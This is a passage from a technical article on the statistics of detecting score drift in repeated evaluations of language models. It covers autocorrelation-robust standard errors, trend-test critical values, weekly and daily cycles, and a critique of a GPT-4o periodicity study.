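The formula σ√(12/T) fails when errors persist from one time point to the next. The simplest model of persistence is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each error carries over a share ρ of the last one and adds a new random part:

u_t = ρu_(t−1) + e_t.

Two errors j steps apart then have correlation ρ^j. The variance of the slope includes a term for every pair of readings, which is the product of their weights and the covariance of their errors. Readings a few steps apart have nearly equal weights, and each pair counts twice. In a long series, autocorrelation therefore multiplies the variance of the slope by

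1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

When the autocorrelation ρ is 0.5, the variance of the estimated slope is three times what it would be if the scores were independent. The standard error is therefore √3, or about 1.73, times as large, which matches the figure in Weatherhead and colleagues. An evaluator who ignored this autocorrelation and tested at the 5% level would report drift in about 26% of series that had none (calculated here from the normal distribution).

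Matalas and Sankarasubramanian (2003), in *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression*, calculated the exact inflation of the slope's variance for series of different lengths. At ρ = 0.5, the inflation is 2.53 for 25 readings and 2.88 for 100, close to the long-series limit of 3. At ρ = 0.9, the limit is 19 but 100 readings give only 13.8, so the long-series formula needs more readings to become accurate. In very short series with strong persistence, the inflation can fall below 1, because the errors barely change during the study and mostly shift the whole line up or down without tilting it.

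Their calculations also show that the inflation depends on correlations at longer lags as well as the correlation between neighbouring readings. They compared three kinds of error with the same lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5, in series of 1,000 readings. The inflation was 2.99 for AR(1) errors, 4.35 for errors whose correlations fade more slowly after the first step, and 19.75 for long-memory errors, whose correlations fade so slowly that their sum has no limit. The sum of many small correlations at long lags can exceed a single large correlation at lag one, which is a particular danger for noisy evaluations.

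### How sampling noise hides autocorrelation

Suppose a score series is the sum of a slow component, which follows an AR(1) with persistence φ, and sampling noise that is independent from one time point to the next. If the slow component makes up a share s of the total variance, the autocorrelation at lag j is sφ^j, because only the slow component is correlated over time. The noise therefore shrinks the autocorrelations but does not make them fade faster. *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling* (Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker, 2015) describes the same effect in psychology, where an analyst who ignores measurement error underestimates how long a person's moods persist. In its data on the daily moods of eight women, roughly 30–50% of the variance was measurement error. In the GPT-4o series, about 97% of the variance is sampling noise.

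With s = 0.03 and φ = 0.9, the lag-one autocorrelation is only 0.027. The inflation of the slope's variance is

1 + 2sφ/(1 − φ) = 1 + 2 × 0.03 × 9 = 1.54.

Sampling noise makes up 97% of the variance and has an inflation of 1. The slow component makes up only 3% but has an inflation of 19, so it contributes 0.57, more than a third of the total. The standard error is therefore 24% larger than the simple formula gives, and a nominal 5% test would give false alarms about 11% of the time. The table shows how this depends on φ when a slow component makes up 3% of the variance and readings are three hours apart.

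| Persistence per step (φ) | Time for a deviation to halve | Lag-one autocorrelation | Inflation of variance | Inflation of standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 hours | 0.015 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 20 hours | 0.027 | 1.54 | 1.24 |
| 0.98 | 4.3 days | 0.029 | 3.94 | 1.98 |

These are the values for long series. With 702 readings, the variance inflation in the last row would be about 3.3. The two lower rows have almost the same lag-one autocorrelation but very different standard errors.

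An autocorrelation plot would not reveal the problem, so a plot that shows no clear autocorrelation doesn't justify using ordinary standard errors. With 702 readings, an estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about 1/√702 = 0.038, which makes the usual 95% band ±0.074. All the true autocorrelations in the table lie well inside that band. Daily averages contain less sampling noise, which raises the lag-one autocorrelation in the φ = 0.9 case to about 0.09. But a three-month study has fewer than 90 daily averages, so the band widens to about ±0.21.

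Estimating φ and correcting for it does not work well here either. Foster and Rahmstorf (2011), in *Global temperature evolution 1979–2010*, found that autocorrelations in temperature records fade more slowly than an AR(1) predicts. They estimated φ by dividing the lag-two autocorrelation by the lag-one autocorrelation and used a formula equivalent to the one above. In the GPT-4o case, this would mean dividing about 0.024 by about 0.027, each with a standard error of 0.038, so the estimate of φ could be almost anything. Assuming a plain AR(1) with ρ = 0.027 instead would give an inflation of only 1.06.

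It is better to use a standard error that allows for autocorrelation from the start than to test for autocorrelation first. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) takes this approach, arguing that a preliminary test introduces its own uncontrolled errors. It instead simulates series with an AR(1) persistence of up to 0.95 and checks how often the final test gives false alarms.

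A slow component also limits how much precision more queries can add. Natoli, White and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Model Estimators and Consistency under an Infill Asymptotic Domain*, studied the effect of adding readings within a fixed window when errors are correlated in time. In one of their cases, a line with a known starting value, going from 10 to 50 readings reduced the variance of the slope estimate by less than 7%, and no number of readings could reduce it much further. In the GPT-4o study, if all the real movement had φ = 0.9, the standard error of total drift would be about 0.013, and unlimited repeats at every time point would lower it only to 0.008 (both figures are reconstructions). Only a longer study would give slow movements more time to average out.

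### Why not generalised least squares

Generalised least squares (GLS) accounts for the correlations between errors, which ordinary least squares ignores when it chooses the line. For AR(1) errors with lag-one correlation ρ, GLS subtracts ρ times the previous reading from each reading, does the same to the dates, and fits a line to the results. If the analyst knows the true correlations, no other unbiased linear method estimates the slope with a smaller variance.

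Generalized least squares estimates the slope of a straight-line trend only slightly more precisely than ordinary least squares. Lee and Lund (2012), in *A Refined Efficiency Rate for Ordinary Least Squares and Generalized Least Squares*, note the long-known result that the two slope estimates have the same variance in long series with stationary errors. They show that for autoregressive errors, the difference between the variances, relative to the variances themselves, shrinks even faster with series length than people had thought.

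GLS needs a model of the correlations, and its usual standard errors are only as reliable as that model. Matalas and Sankarasubramanian tested the subtraction step on errors that were not AR(1), using the correct lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5. When the errors had long memory, the slope's variance in series of 1,000 readings was still 6.6 times the ordinary value. In a noisy evaluation with ρ = 0.027, the subtraction would reduce the inflation only from 1.54 to 1.46 (a reconstruction).

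In *HAR Inference*, Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues give another reason to avoid GLS: in many economic applications, it does not converge on the right answer. This can happen when past errors influence the explanatory variable. It isn't a concern in a drift test, because the explanatory variable is time, which a model's scores cannot influence.

GLS is more useful when errors are so persistent that they resemble a random walk, in which each change lasts indefinitely. *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors* finds that in that case the Cochrane-Orcutt version of GLS, which drops the first reading, performs poorly, and that the Prais-Winsten version, which keeps it, is better. But a random walk in a model's expected score would be hard to recognize under this much sampling noise, and an evaluator who guessed wrong would gain little. Most analysts therefore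 keep the least-squares slope and correct its standard error, usually with the Newey-West formula, as Tschisgale and Wulff did.

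## Standard errors that allow for autocorrelation and unequal variance

The Newey-West formula starts from the error in the fitted slope. Putting the trend model into the least-squares formula gives

b − β = Σ(t − t̄)u_t / Σ(t − t̄)².

The denominator is known, so all the uncertainty comes from the numerator, a sum of products of centred time (t − t̄) and errors. The simple formula σ√(12/T) assumes that the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A HAC standard error instead uses variances and covariances estimated from the data.

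### The calculation on eight points

Suppose an evaluation ran on eight days and gave the scores below, out of 100. Eight scores are far too few for a real test, but the steps are the same for 700. The least-squares line falls by exactly one point a day, from 66 to 59.

| Time point | Score | Centred time | Fitted line | Residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | −3.5 | 66 | 2 | −7 |
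| 2 | 66 | −2.5 | 65 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 63 | −1.5 | 64 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 60 | −0.5 | 63 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 62 | 0.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 59 | 1.5 | 61 | −2 | −3 |
| 7 | 61 | 2.5 | 60 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 61 | 3.5 | 59 | 2 | 7 |

The residuals, score minus fitted line, stand in for the unknown errors. Multiplying each by its centred time gives the products z_t in the last column. Next come the autocovariances of these products. By hand it is easier to leave out the division by T, which would cancel later anyway, and work with the sums

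c_j = Σ z_t z_(t−j).

At lag zero this is the sum of the squared products, c₀ = 124. At lag one it is the sum of each product times the one before it, c₁ = 26. The Newey-West estimate adds these up with weights that decline in a straight line:

V = c₀ + 2Σ(1 − j/S)c_j, for j from 1 to S − 1.

With a lag length S of 2, only lag one counts, and its weight is 1/2. So V = 124 + 2 × ½ × 26 = 150. The last step takes the square root and divides by Σ(t − t̄)², which is 42 here:

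SE(b) = √150/42 = 0.292.

The slope of −1 therefore has a t-statistic of −3.43, and the total drift is −8 points with a standard error of 2.3. Using only c₀ would give a slope standard error of 0.265, which allows for unequal variance but not for autocorrelation. The ordinary formula, which allows for neither, gives 0.309. The HAC standard error is smaller than the ordinary one here, as it often is in short series, for reasons that have little to do with the data being well behaved.

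### Why the weights decline

The Newey-West estimator shrinks the autocovariances because a variance estimate that gives them full weight can be negative, even though the true variance counts each of them in full. If eight products alternated between 1 and −1, then c₀ would be 8 and c₁ would be −7, and full weight on lag one would give a variance estimate of 8 − 2 × 7 = −6. The Newey-West weight of 1/2 gives 8 − 7 = 1.

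With the declining weights, the estimate can never be negative, because it equals a sum of squares divided by S. Each square is the squared total of the products inside a window of S neighbouring positions. The window moves along the series one step at a time, including the steps where it extends past either end. Two products that are j steps apart appear together in S − j windows, so their product enters the estimate with weight (S − j)/S, which is the Newey-West weight. In the example, the nine windows have squared totals of 49, 90.25, 1, 9, 2.25, 9, 0.25, 90.25 and 49, which add up to 300. Dividing by S = 2 gives 150.

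Giving every available lag full weight also fails, because the estimated variance is then always exactly zero. V becomes the square of the sum of all the products, and the least-squares line makes this sum zero. Some cut-off is therefore necessary, and a later section covers the choice of S.

### Unequal variance in evaluation scores

The noise in pass/fail scores shrinks as the pass rate nears 0 or 1 and as the number of repeats grows. If a rate limit cuts the queries at each time point from ten to five, the variance of the sampling noise doubles.

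The effect of unequal variance on the slope's standard error depends on when the noisy readings occur. The slope's variance weights each reading's variance by the square of its distance from the middle of the study, and the first and last quarters of the window supply seven eighths of Σ(t − t̄)². Suppose a team asks five queries per time point in those two quarters and ten in the middle half. The equal-variance formula would use the average variance, which is 1.5 times the variance in the middle half, but the correctly weighted average is 1.875 times. The formula's standard error would therefore be about 11% too small.

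A steady change in variance, however, does almost no harm. If the variance grows linearly from start to finish, the higher variance in the second half offsets the lower variance in the first, and the equal-variance formula gives the right standard error. A pass rate that falls gradually from 90% to 80% comes close to this case. A HAC standard error uses the squared products themselves, so it handles either pattern without the analyst specifying which one applies.

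### Why ±1.96 gives too many false alarms

Most users divide the slope by its Newey-West standard error and compare the result with ±1.96, the 5% threshold of the normal distribution. That threshold would be right if the standard error were exact, but in practice the standard error is noisy and tends to be too small.

Part of the shortfall comes from the weights. Take errors that follow an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.7. Their long-run variance is 5.67 times their ordinary variance. With S = 5, the Newey-West weights capture only 54% of it on average, so the standard error is 26% too small. A test at ±1.96 would then reject about 15% of the time even if the estimate had no noise at all. With S = 19, the weights capture 86%, and the standard error is only about 8% too small. (These are reconstructions from the formula.)

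A longer lag therefore reduces the bias, but it makes the estimate noisier, because a series contains fewer separate long windows than short ones. This noise sometimes makes the standard error too small and the t-statistic too large, so t-statistics fall beyond ±1.96 more often than they would under a normal distribution. A longer lag also worsens a second bias, which arises because the fitted line follows some of the slow movement in the errors, leaving less of it in the residuals.

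Fixed-b critical values correct for the noise and for the bias from fitting. The older theory assumes that S/T shrinks to zero as the series grows, so the estimated long-run variance converges to the true value and the threshold is 1.96 whatever S is. Fixed-b theory instead holds b = S/T constant, so the estimate stays random however long the series is. The t-statistic then follows a non-normal distribution with no unknown parameters, and its thresholds can be found by simulation. Vogelsang (2026) points out in *Testing Hypotheses About Ratios of Linear Trend Slopes in Systems of Equations* that both these thresholds and the test's behaviour depend on the lag length and the weights.

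A rough calculation gives the size of the correction. John Tukey approximated the noise in such a variance estimate by a number of degrees of freedom, which is 1.5/b for Newey-West. Fitting an average also lowers the estimate by a fraction of about b. For a test of a mean with 200 readings and S = 19, b is 19/200 = 0.095, which gives about 16 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.12/√(1 − 0.095), or about 2.2 (a reconstruction). Lazarus and colleagues warn in slides on their work that Tukey's approximation alone is not very good for Newey-West in this range, so simulation is the better way to get an exact threshold.

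Fixed-b critical values do not correct the bias from the weights. If most of the autocovariance lies at lags longer than S, the test will still reject too often.

### The simulation with 200 observations

Lazarus and colleagues measured how much these corrections help. They generated pairs of unrelated series with 200 observations each, regressed one on the other, and counted how often a nominal 5% test found a relationship. Both series followed an AR(1) process, with coefficients set so that the product of the two series had an autocorrelation of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The textbook test used a lag length of 5 and the normal threshold, and the longer lag was 19.

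| Test | Dependence 0.3 | Dependence 0.5 | Dependence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newey-West, short lag, normal threshold | 8.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Newey-West, longer lag, fixed-b threshold | 6.7% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Equal-weighted cosine test | 6.2% | 7.1% | 9.7% |

When autocorrelation is strongest, the textbook test gives false alarms more than three times as often as it should. The other two tests remove more than half of the excess, but their false alarm rates are still above 5%.

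Computing the standard error as if the null hypothesis were true lowers the rates further. At a dependence of 0.7, Lazarus and colleagues found 7.4% for Newey-West with the longer lag and 6.3% for the cosine test. In a drift test, this would mean measuring deviations from the overall average instead of from the fitted line. But if the scores are drifting, those deviations include the drift, which inflates the standard error and makes the drift harder to detect. Lazarus and colleagues found the loss of power could be large, and they recommend the ordinary residuals.

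The longer lag also has a drawback, but a smaller one. They built simulated series to resemble 207 American economic series and tested the mean of each. They measured each test's loss of power relative to an ideal test that knows the true long-run variance, after adjusting thresholds to equalize the tests' false-alarm rates. For 95% of the series, the false-alarm rate was at most 15% with the textbook test, 7% with the longer lag and 6% with the cosine test. The corresponding limits on the loss of power were 3, 7 and 8 percentage points. An evaluator who expects to investigate every alarm will usually accept the greater loss of power in exchange for fewer false alarms.

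### The cosine test

The equal-weighted cosine test estimates the long-run variance without adding up autocovariances. It takes the products z_t and measures how closely they follow each of a set of slow waves. For wave number j, the calculation is

Λ_j = √(2/T) Σ z_t cos(πj(t − ½)/T).

The first wave falls once from its peak to its trough over the whole study. The second falls and rises again, and higher waves go up and down more often. The estimate is the average of the squared Λ_j for the first ν waves. Strong slow movements in the products make these squares large, and slow movements are what make an average or a slope uncertain.

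In a long stationary series, the Λ_j behave like independent draws from a normal distribution whose variance is the long-run variance. Averaging ν of their squares is then like estimating a variance from ν independent readings, so the thresholds come from an ordinary Student's t table with ν degrees of freedom. The simulation above used 14 waves, for which the 5% threshold is 2.145. Newey-West gives its lags unequal weights, so its t-statistic has no such standard distribution.

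*Optimal HAR inference* (Dou, 2024) derives the best possible tests for a mean when the analyst can put an upper limit on the persistence of the data. The cosine test performs nearly as well, provided that its critical value is adjusted for that limit.

### Time is not a stationary regressor

All of these results assume that the explanatory variable is stationary, like the errors. In a drift test the explanatory variable is the date, which always increases. Even if the errors are stationary, the products (t − t̄)u_t are not, because their variance is small in the middle of the study and large at both ends.

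The cosine test is the clearest example of what can go wrong when a test is applied to the residuals from a fitted trend. Its first wave falls steadily across the study and closely resembles a straight line, so fitting the line removes 98.6% of the wave's variance (calculated here from the overlap between the two shapes). One of the test's 14 terms would therefore be close to zero whatever the true long-run variance was. *Robust trend inference with series variance estimator and testing-optimal smoothing parameter* (Sun, 2011) solves this by replacing the cosines with other curves, chosen so that the test statistic for a trend again follows a standard distribution. In the paper's simulations, the new test controlled false alarms as well as an earlier fixed-b trend test and had as much power as the conventional test.

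For Newey-West and similar estimates, Bunzel and Vogelsang (2003), in *Powerful Trend Function Tests That are Robust to Strong Serial Correlation*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2005, state outright that the earlier fixed-b results do not apply to trends. They derive new ones. They also use a simpler standard error. Because the dates are fixed in advance, the only unknown in the slope's variance is the long-run variance of the errors, Ω. It is enough to estimate Ω from the autocovariances of the residuals, without multiplying them by time, and to calculate

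SE(b) = √(Ω̂/Σ(t − t̄)²).

In the eight-point example, the squared residuals add up to 24 and the products of neighbouring residuals add up to 4. With S = 2, Ω̂ = (24 + 4)/8 = 3.5 and the standard error is √(3.5/42) = 0.289, close to the earlier 0.292. The two will not always be this close. The residual version assumes constant noise variance, so it would fail for the team that changed its number of repeats at both ends of the study. The product version, which general regression software computes, allows for such changes but is noisier because the few weeks at each end dominate it.

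The two versions need critical values from different tables. The rough calculation used above for a mean extends to a trend, except that fitting a level and a slope lowers the residual version by a fraction of about 2b instead of b. For one of Bunzel and Vogelsang's tests, this calculation gives a critical value of 2.05, compared with their simulated value of 2.052.

### Critical values made for trends

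Evaluators seldom know how persistent the errors are, and at the extreme the errors may follow a random walk. Vogelsang (1998), in *Trend Function Hypothesis Testing in the Presence of Serial Correlation*, designed tests that don't require an estimate of the autocorrelation and are valid whether or not the errors follow a random walk. One test uses the running total of the scores. If the scores follow a line with slope β, then β multiplies (t² + t)/2 in their running total, so a regression of the running total on t and (t² + t)/2 also estimates the slope.

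To guard against a random walk in the errors, the method multiplies the t-statistic by e^(−cJ), where J measures how much the regression's fit improves when it includes powers of time up to the ninth. If the errors are stationary and the series is long, the extra powers explain almost nothing, so J is near zero and the factor is near 1. The powers fit the broad curves of a random walk well, so in that case J is large and the factor shrinks the t-statistic. The constant c is chosen so that the significance threshold is the same for stationary and random-walk errors.

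Bunzel and Vogelsang compared several sets of weights and recommend the Daniell weights, sin(πx)/(πx) with x = j/S, which are smoother than those of Newey-West. They pair a short lag (b = 0.02) with the factor above, and a long lag (b = 0.16) with a similar factor based on running totals of the residuals. For a two-sided 5% test of a slope, the thresholds are 2.052 for the short lag, 3.035 for the long lag and 2.134 for Vogelsang's running-total test. The short-lag test has the most power when the errors are stationary, and the long-lag test has the most when they follow a random walk.

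Some of the series that Bunzel and Vogelsang simulated closely resemble scores from a noisy evaluation. They used an AR(1) in which each random shock is partly reversed at the next step, which has the same autocorrelations as a slowly changing component plus independent sampling noise. They ran one-sided 5% tests on series of 200 readings. The shares of variance in the table are reconstructed from their settings.

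| Errors | Short lag (b = 0.02) | Long lag (b = 0.16) | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| AR(1) with coefficient 0.9 | 4.5% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Slow part with coefficient 0.9, 16% of variance, plus noise | 12.9% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Slow part with coefficient 0.95, 32% of variance, plus noise | 19.3% | 5.7% | 10.8% |
| Random walk plus noise | 31.4% | 13.3% | 20.8% |

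The short-lag test works well when persistence is visible but fails when noise obscures it. The noise keeps J small, so the protective factor has little effect, and a lag length of 4 misses most of the slow component's autocovariances. The long-lag test performs much better. The distortion should be milder for the GPT-4o series, where any slow component is probably a much smaller share of the variance, but it would go in the same direction.

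Researchers later developed several tests intended to have more power. *A simple, robust and powerful test of the trend hypothesis* presents a statistic that follows the normal distribution in long series, whether the errors are stationary or a random walk, so it needs no special table. Its false-alarm rate falls below the nominal rate when the errors are close to a random walk but not exactly one. *Robust tests for a linear trend with an application to equity indices* reports better power in realistic sample sizes than Vogelsang's 1998 tests and those of Bunzel and Vogelsang. *Testing for a trend with persistent errors* (Elliott, 2020) develops further tests for the same problem. Most of this work concerns economic series, where persistence is easy to see and measurement noise is modest. An evaluator should therefore first try any of these tests on simulated scores with realistic sampling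 noise and no drift.

### What the software does by default

Three widely used programs compute the Newey-West standard error but can give different results for the same data. All three take a maximum lag L, so S = L + 1.

| Software | Maximum lag | Small-sample correction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| statsmodels (Python), HAC option when fitting | The user must choose it | Off | Normal distribution |
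| sandwich (R), NeweyWest function | Chosen from the data | Off | None; the function returns only variances |
| Stata, newey command | The user must choose it | On | t distribution with T − 2 degrees of freedom |

For a straight line, Stata's correction multiplies the variance by T/(T − 2). In the eight-point example with L = 1, statsmodels would give a standard error of 0.292 and a p-value of 0.0006, while Stata would give 0.337 and 0.025. With 702 time points, the two programs give almost the same results, because the correction changes the standard error by less than 0.2% and the t distribution with 700 degrees of freedom is almost normal.

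R's function differs more because it applies prewhitening by default. It fits a first-order autoregression to the products, estimates the long-run variance of what remains, and then adds back the persistence it removed. This works well when an autoregression describes the data. When sampling noise hides a slow component, the fitted coefficient will be close to zero and prewhitening will change little. Lazarus and colleagues left prewhitened estimates out of their comparison because those estimates have no known fixed-b distribution. Matching R's result to the other two requires setting the lag by hand and turning prewhitening off.

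None of the three uses fixed-b critical values by default. Stata users can get them from an add-on, harreg, which Lazarus (2026) announced in *New package on SSC*. It uses the cosine test by default and also offers Newey-West with fixed-b critical values. Its methods come from the 2018 work on stationary regressors, so its p-values for a trend are approximate. Because defaults can change between versions, a report on drift should state the lag, the correction, the reference distribution and the software version.

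### The trend test on GPT-4o

Tschisgale and Wulff used a Newey-West standard error with a lag that covered seven days, the longest they expected dependence to last. The slope had a t-statistic of −1.01 and a p-value of 0.303, so they concluded that there was no systematic drift.

The published t-statistic and p-value do not quite match. Under the normal distribution, t = −1.01 gives p = 0.312. Rounding cannot explain the gap, since any value that rounds to −1.01 gives a p-value between 0.310 and 0.315. Using a t distribution would widen the gap, because it gives a slightly larger p-value. A t-statistic of −1.03 would give p = 0.303, so one of the published figures may be wrong, but the conclusion is the same either way.

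The threshold matters more. Seven days are 56 steps of three hours, so S is 57 if the authors entered 56 as the maximum lag, and b is 57/702 = 0.081. By the rough calculation for trends, the 5% threshold is then about 2.3 for the residual version of the standard error and 2.4 to 2.5 for the product version that regression software normally computes. Anyone who used ±1.96 with the product version would get false alarms in about 10% of series with no drift, even if the errors were completely independent. (These figures are reconstructions that assume normally distributed errors of equal variance.)

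This problem did not change Tschisgale and Wulff's conclusion, because their test did not reject the null hypothesis. A corrected p-value would be between 0.36 and 0.40, higher than the one they published. If the t-statistic had been −2.1, the correction would have changed the result. Software that uses a normal threshold would have reported significant drift at p = 0.036, but the drift would not have been significant under a threshold made for trends.

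## Daily and weekly cycles: finding them and keeping them out of the slope

A cycle in the scores can cause an error in the slope, which a better significance threshold won't fix because it only corrects for noise in the standard error. If scores are always lower at weekends, a series that runs from a Monday to a Sunday starts high and ends low, so a straight line fitted to it will tilt downwards.

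### How far a cycle can tilt the line

Suppose the expected score has no drift but follows a weekly wave of amplitude A, rising A above its average and falling A below it once a week. The study lasts n whole weeks, with runs spread evenly over each week. The false slope produced by the wave is its contribution to the numerator of the least-squares slope formula, divided by the sum of squared centred times.

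The wave averages zero over each week, so only its alignment with time inside the week matters. The worst case is a wave that starts each week at its average level, peaks early in the week and bottoms out late. With time in days, each week then contributes 49A/(2π) to the size of the numerator. The denominator is (7n)³/12. Multiplying the slope by the length of the study, 7n days, gives

false total drift = 7n × n × 49A/(2π) × 12/(7n)³ = 6A/(πn) ≈ 1.9A/n.

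A weekly wave with an amplitude of 3 points can produce a false drift of 2.9 points in a two-week study, but only 0.5 points in a twelve-week one. Whether the false drift is upward or downward depends on the day the study starts. If the study starts at the wave's peak or trough, the wave produces no false drift.

Other weekly patterns have a similar effect. If scores are 3 points lower on Saturdays and Sundays, two weeks of data starting on a Monday show a false decline of 1.8 points, while two weeks starting on a Saturday show a false rise of the same size.

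Running the evaluation for a whole number of weeks keeps a weekly cycle from biasing the average score, but the cycle can still bias the slope. Ending halfway through a week would remove almost all the false drift from a simple weekly wave, but it would maximize the false drift from a pattern that repeats twice a week, so no length is safe against every pattern.

The same formula applies to a daily wave, with n counted in days. In a study with eight runs a day for 88 days, a daily wave of 3 points adds less than 0.1 points of false drift. This limit depends on the runs covering the whole day.

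### Aliasing

In aliasing, a cycle sampled too rarely looks like a slower one. In the extreme case, an evaluation that always runs at the same hour samples a daily cycle at the same point each time, so the cycle shifts every score by the same amount. This cannot change the slope of the trend line, but the average score describes only that hour, and the evaluator cannot tell how different the other hours are.

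Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) used this kind of schedule in *GardenBench*, a benchmark of about a hundred pass/fail questions. They ran it at 2:00 a.m. Eastern Standard Time from August 17 to August 31, 2026, testing most models every day and some of the more expensive ones once a week. Weekly runs also hide a weekly cycle if they always fall on the same weekday. *GardenBench* reports day-to-day fluctuations for all the models but no consistent rise or fall for any of them. In a series this short, a weekly wave of 3 points could have created or hidden more than 2 points of drift.

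A start time that slips is worse than a fixed one. If runs are 24 hours and 10 minutes apart, each starts ten minutes later in the day than the last, and the start time takes 144 steps, or 145 days, to move through the whole day. A daily cycle then appears in the scores as a 145-day wave. A three-month study covers only about 60% of that wave, which can look very much like drift. In the worst case, the false total drift is 2.6 times the cycle's amplitude, so a daily cycle with an amplitude of 3 points would appear as a drift of almost 8 points.

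Climate scientists have the same problem with weather satellites. As the University of Reading explains, some satellites cross the equator at a local time that slowly shifts over the years. They therefore measure temperature or humidity at a shifting point in its daily cycle, which adds a false trend to the record.

Someone who can do only about one run a day can avoid both problems by starting a run every 27 hours. Eight runs then cover all eight three-hour slots of the day, and 56 runs cover every slot of the week in nine weeks. A daily cycle appears as a nine-day wave and can produce a false drift of at most 0.27A over the nine weeks.

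When the clocks go back in autumn, a daily run scheduled in local time starts an hour later in UTC. If the model's daily cycle stays fixed in UTC, the score can shift by as much as 0.26A, where A is the cycle's amplitude, and stay there until spring. A shift of that size in the middle of a study can add as much as 0.39A to the estimated total drift, or 1.2 points if A is 3 points.

Scheduling in UTC prevents this jump, but the cycle may still shift if it depends on user demand, because users follow local time. In autumn 2025, most of North America changed its clocks a week after Germany, so demand from the two regions shifted in different weeks. If runs are spread around the clock, an hour's shift hardly changes the daily average.

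### The spectrum of the GPT-4o series

Tschisgale and Wulff used Fourier analysis to look for cycles in their GPT-4o scores. This method describes a series as a sum of sine waves with different periods. The power at a frequency measures the strength of the wave at that frequency, and a plot of power against frequency is called a spectrum.

They estimated the spectrum by Welch's method, which cuts the series into overlapping segments, here 175 time points or about 22 days long. It reduces the weight of readings near the ends of each segment, calculates a spectrum for each segment, and averages the results. The average is less noisy than a single spectrum of the whole series but coarser, because short segments cannot separate waves with similar periods. The spectrum had 87 frequencies above zero, in steps of about 0.046 cycles per day.

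To set a significance threshold, they shuffled the series 1,000 times, which removes any pattern over time, and recalculated the spectrum after each shuffle. Six frequencies were significant, meaning their power was higher than in 95% of the shuffled series.

None of the six peaks is at 24 hours, where one would expect a daily cycle to appear. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm whose strength or shape changes over the week. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one produces two waves, called sidebands, with frequencies of 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles per day, or periods of 21 and 28 hours. The 24-hour wave itself may be weak or absent. A daily rhythm that is not a sine wave also contains 12-hour and 8-hour waves, which have their own sidebands.

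The table compares each peak with the wave that Tschisgale and Wulff attribute it to. The last column gives the reconstructed distance between the two in frequency steps.

| Peak | Power | Proposed source | Distance in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.000251 | Weekly cycle, 7 days | 0.1 |
| 5.5 days | 0.000210 | Weekly cycle, 7 days | 0.9 |
| 30.9 hours | 0.000224 | Sideband of 24 hours, at 28.0 hours | 1.8 |
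| 21.0 hours | 0.000271 | Sideband of 24 hours, at 21.0 hours | 0.0 |
| 9.6 hours | 0.000229 | Sideband of 12 hours, at 11.2 hours | 8.1 |
| 8.6 hours | 0.000207 | Sideband of 8 hours, at 8.4 hours | 1.5 |

Tschisgale and Wulff calculate that the six waves account for 20.3% of the variance of the time-point averages. The sum of the waves spans 0.139 from its highest to its lowest point, or about 14% of the scoring scale. They conclude that the model's performance varies periodically by an amount that matters in practice.

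The model's average score was lowest on Mondays, nearly as low on Tuesdays and Sundays, and higher from Wednesday to Saturday. Scores were generally higher between 06:00 and 18:00 German time than between 21:00 and 03:00. Of the 56 weekday-and-hour slots, Wednesday at 09:00 had the highest average and Tuesday at 03:00 had the lowest.

### Could the peaks be noise?

The threshold allows a 5% false-alarm rate at each frequency separately. With 87 frequencies, noise alone should push about four over it, not many fewer than the six that crossed it. If the frequencies were independent, a series without cycles would produce six or more significant frequencies about 27% of the time. Neighbouring frequencies are correlated, however, because Welch's method spreads each wave over several of them. Tschisgale and Wulff describe the peaks at 7.3 and 5.5 days as probably a single broad one.

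The heights of the peaks are also unremarkable. For pure noise with the published variance, Welch's method with these settings gives an average power of about 0.00012 and a 5% threshold of about 0.00021. The six published powers run from 0.000207 to 0.000271. At least one peak as high as the tallest would appear in roughly four out of ten series of pure noise. A threshold that allowed for all 87 frequencies would be about 0.00034, and none of the six peaks reaches it. (These figures are reconstructions that assume normally distributed noise.)

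The share of 20.3% has a similar weakness. It is the sum of the six powers divided by the variance of the series, so a frequency that barely reaches the threshold adds 3 percentage points, and four false peaks would add 12. The powers of all the frequencies also add up to about 1.5 times the variance, because the ends of the segments get less weight. Dividing by the total power instead would lower the share to 13.5%. Even that is far above the 3% that the earlier split between sampling noise and real movement suggests, and somewhat above the upper end of that estimate's range.

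The swing of 0.139 depends on the same peaks. Four noise waves at the threshold could add up to a swing of as much as 0.12 if their peaks and troughs lined up. Noise also widens the gap between the best and worst slots. Each slot average uses only 12 or 13 time points, so noise alone would separate the highest and lowest of the 56 averages by about 0.11.

The peaks match the predicted periods only in part. The 21.0-hour peak is exactly where a weekly modulation of a daily rhythm would produce one, and the 7.3-day peak is at the nearest available frequency to a week. Tschisgale and Wulff mostly attribute the other mismatches to the spectrum's limited resolution, but that isn't enough to explain them. A steady wave at 28.0 hours would be strongest at 27.6 hours and would leave less than half a percent of its power at 30.9 hours. A cycle that kept changing shape could spread its power further,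 but it would also be harder to distinguish from noise.

The 9.6-hour peak doesn't fit. The sidebands of a 12-hour wave have periods of 12.9 and 11.2 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff give them as 10.6 and 9.2 hours, which would wrongly put this peak between them. More complicated weekly patterns add sidebands at every multiple of one seventh of a cycle per day. Every frequency is within 1.6 steps of one of those multiples, so almost any peak would fit a theory that includes them all.

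Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as the cause, which fits part of the pattern. Nine in the morning in Germany is three in the morning in New York, and they note that North Americans make up a large part of ChatGPT's users. Server load is a harder explanation for the low average on Sundays, when demand should be lower. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of services that host open-weight models, found that requests were fewest around 6 to 8 a.m. and peaked around 3 to 4 p.m., with stronger concentrations on weekdays.

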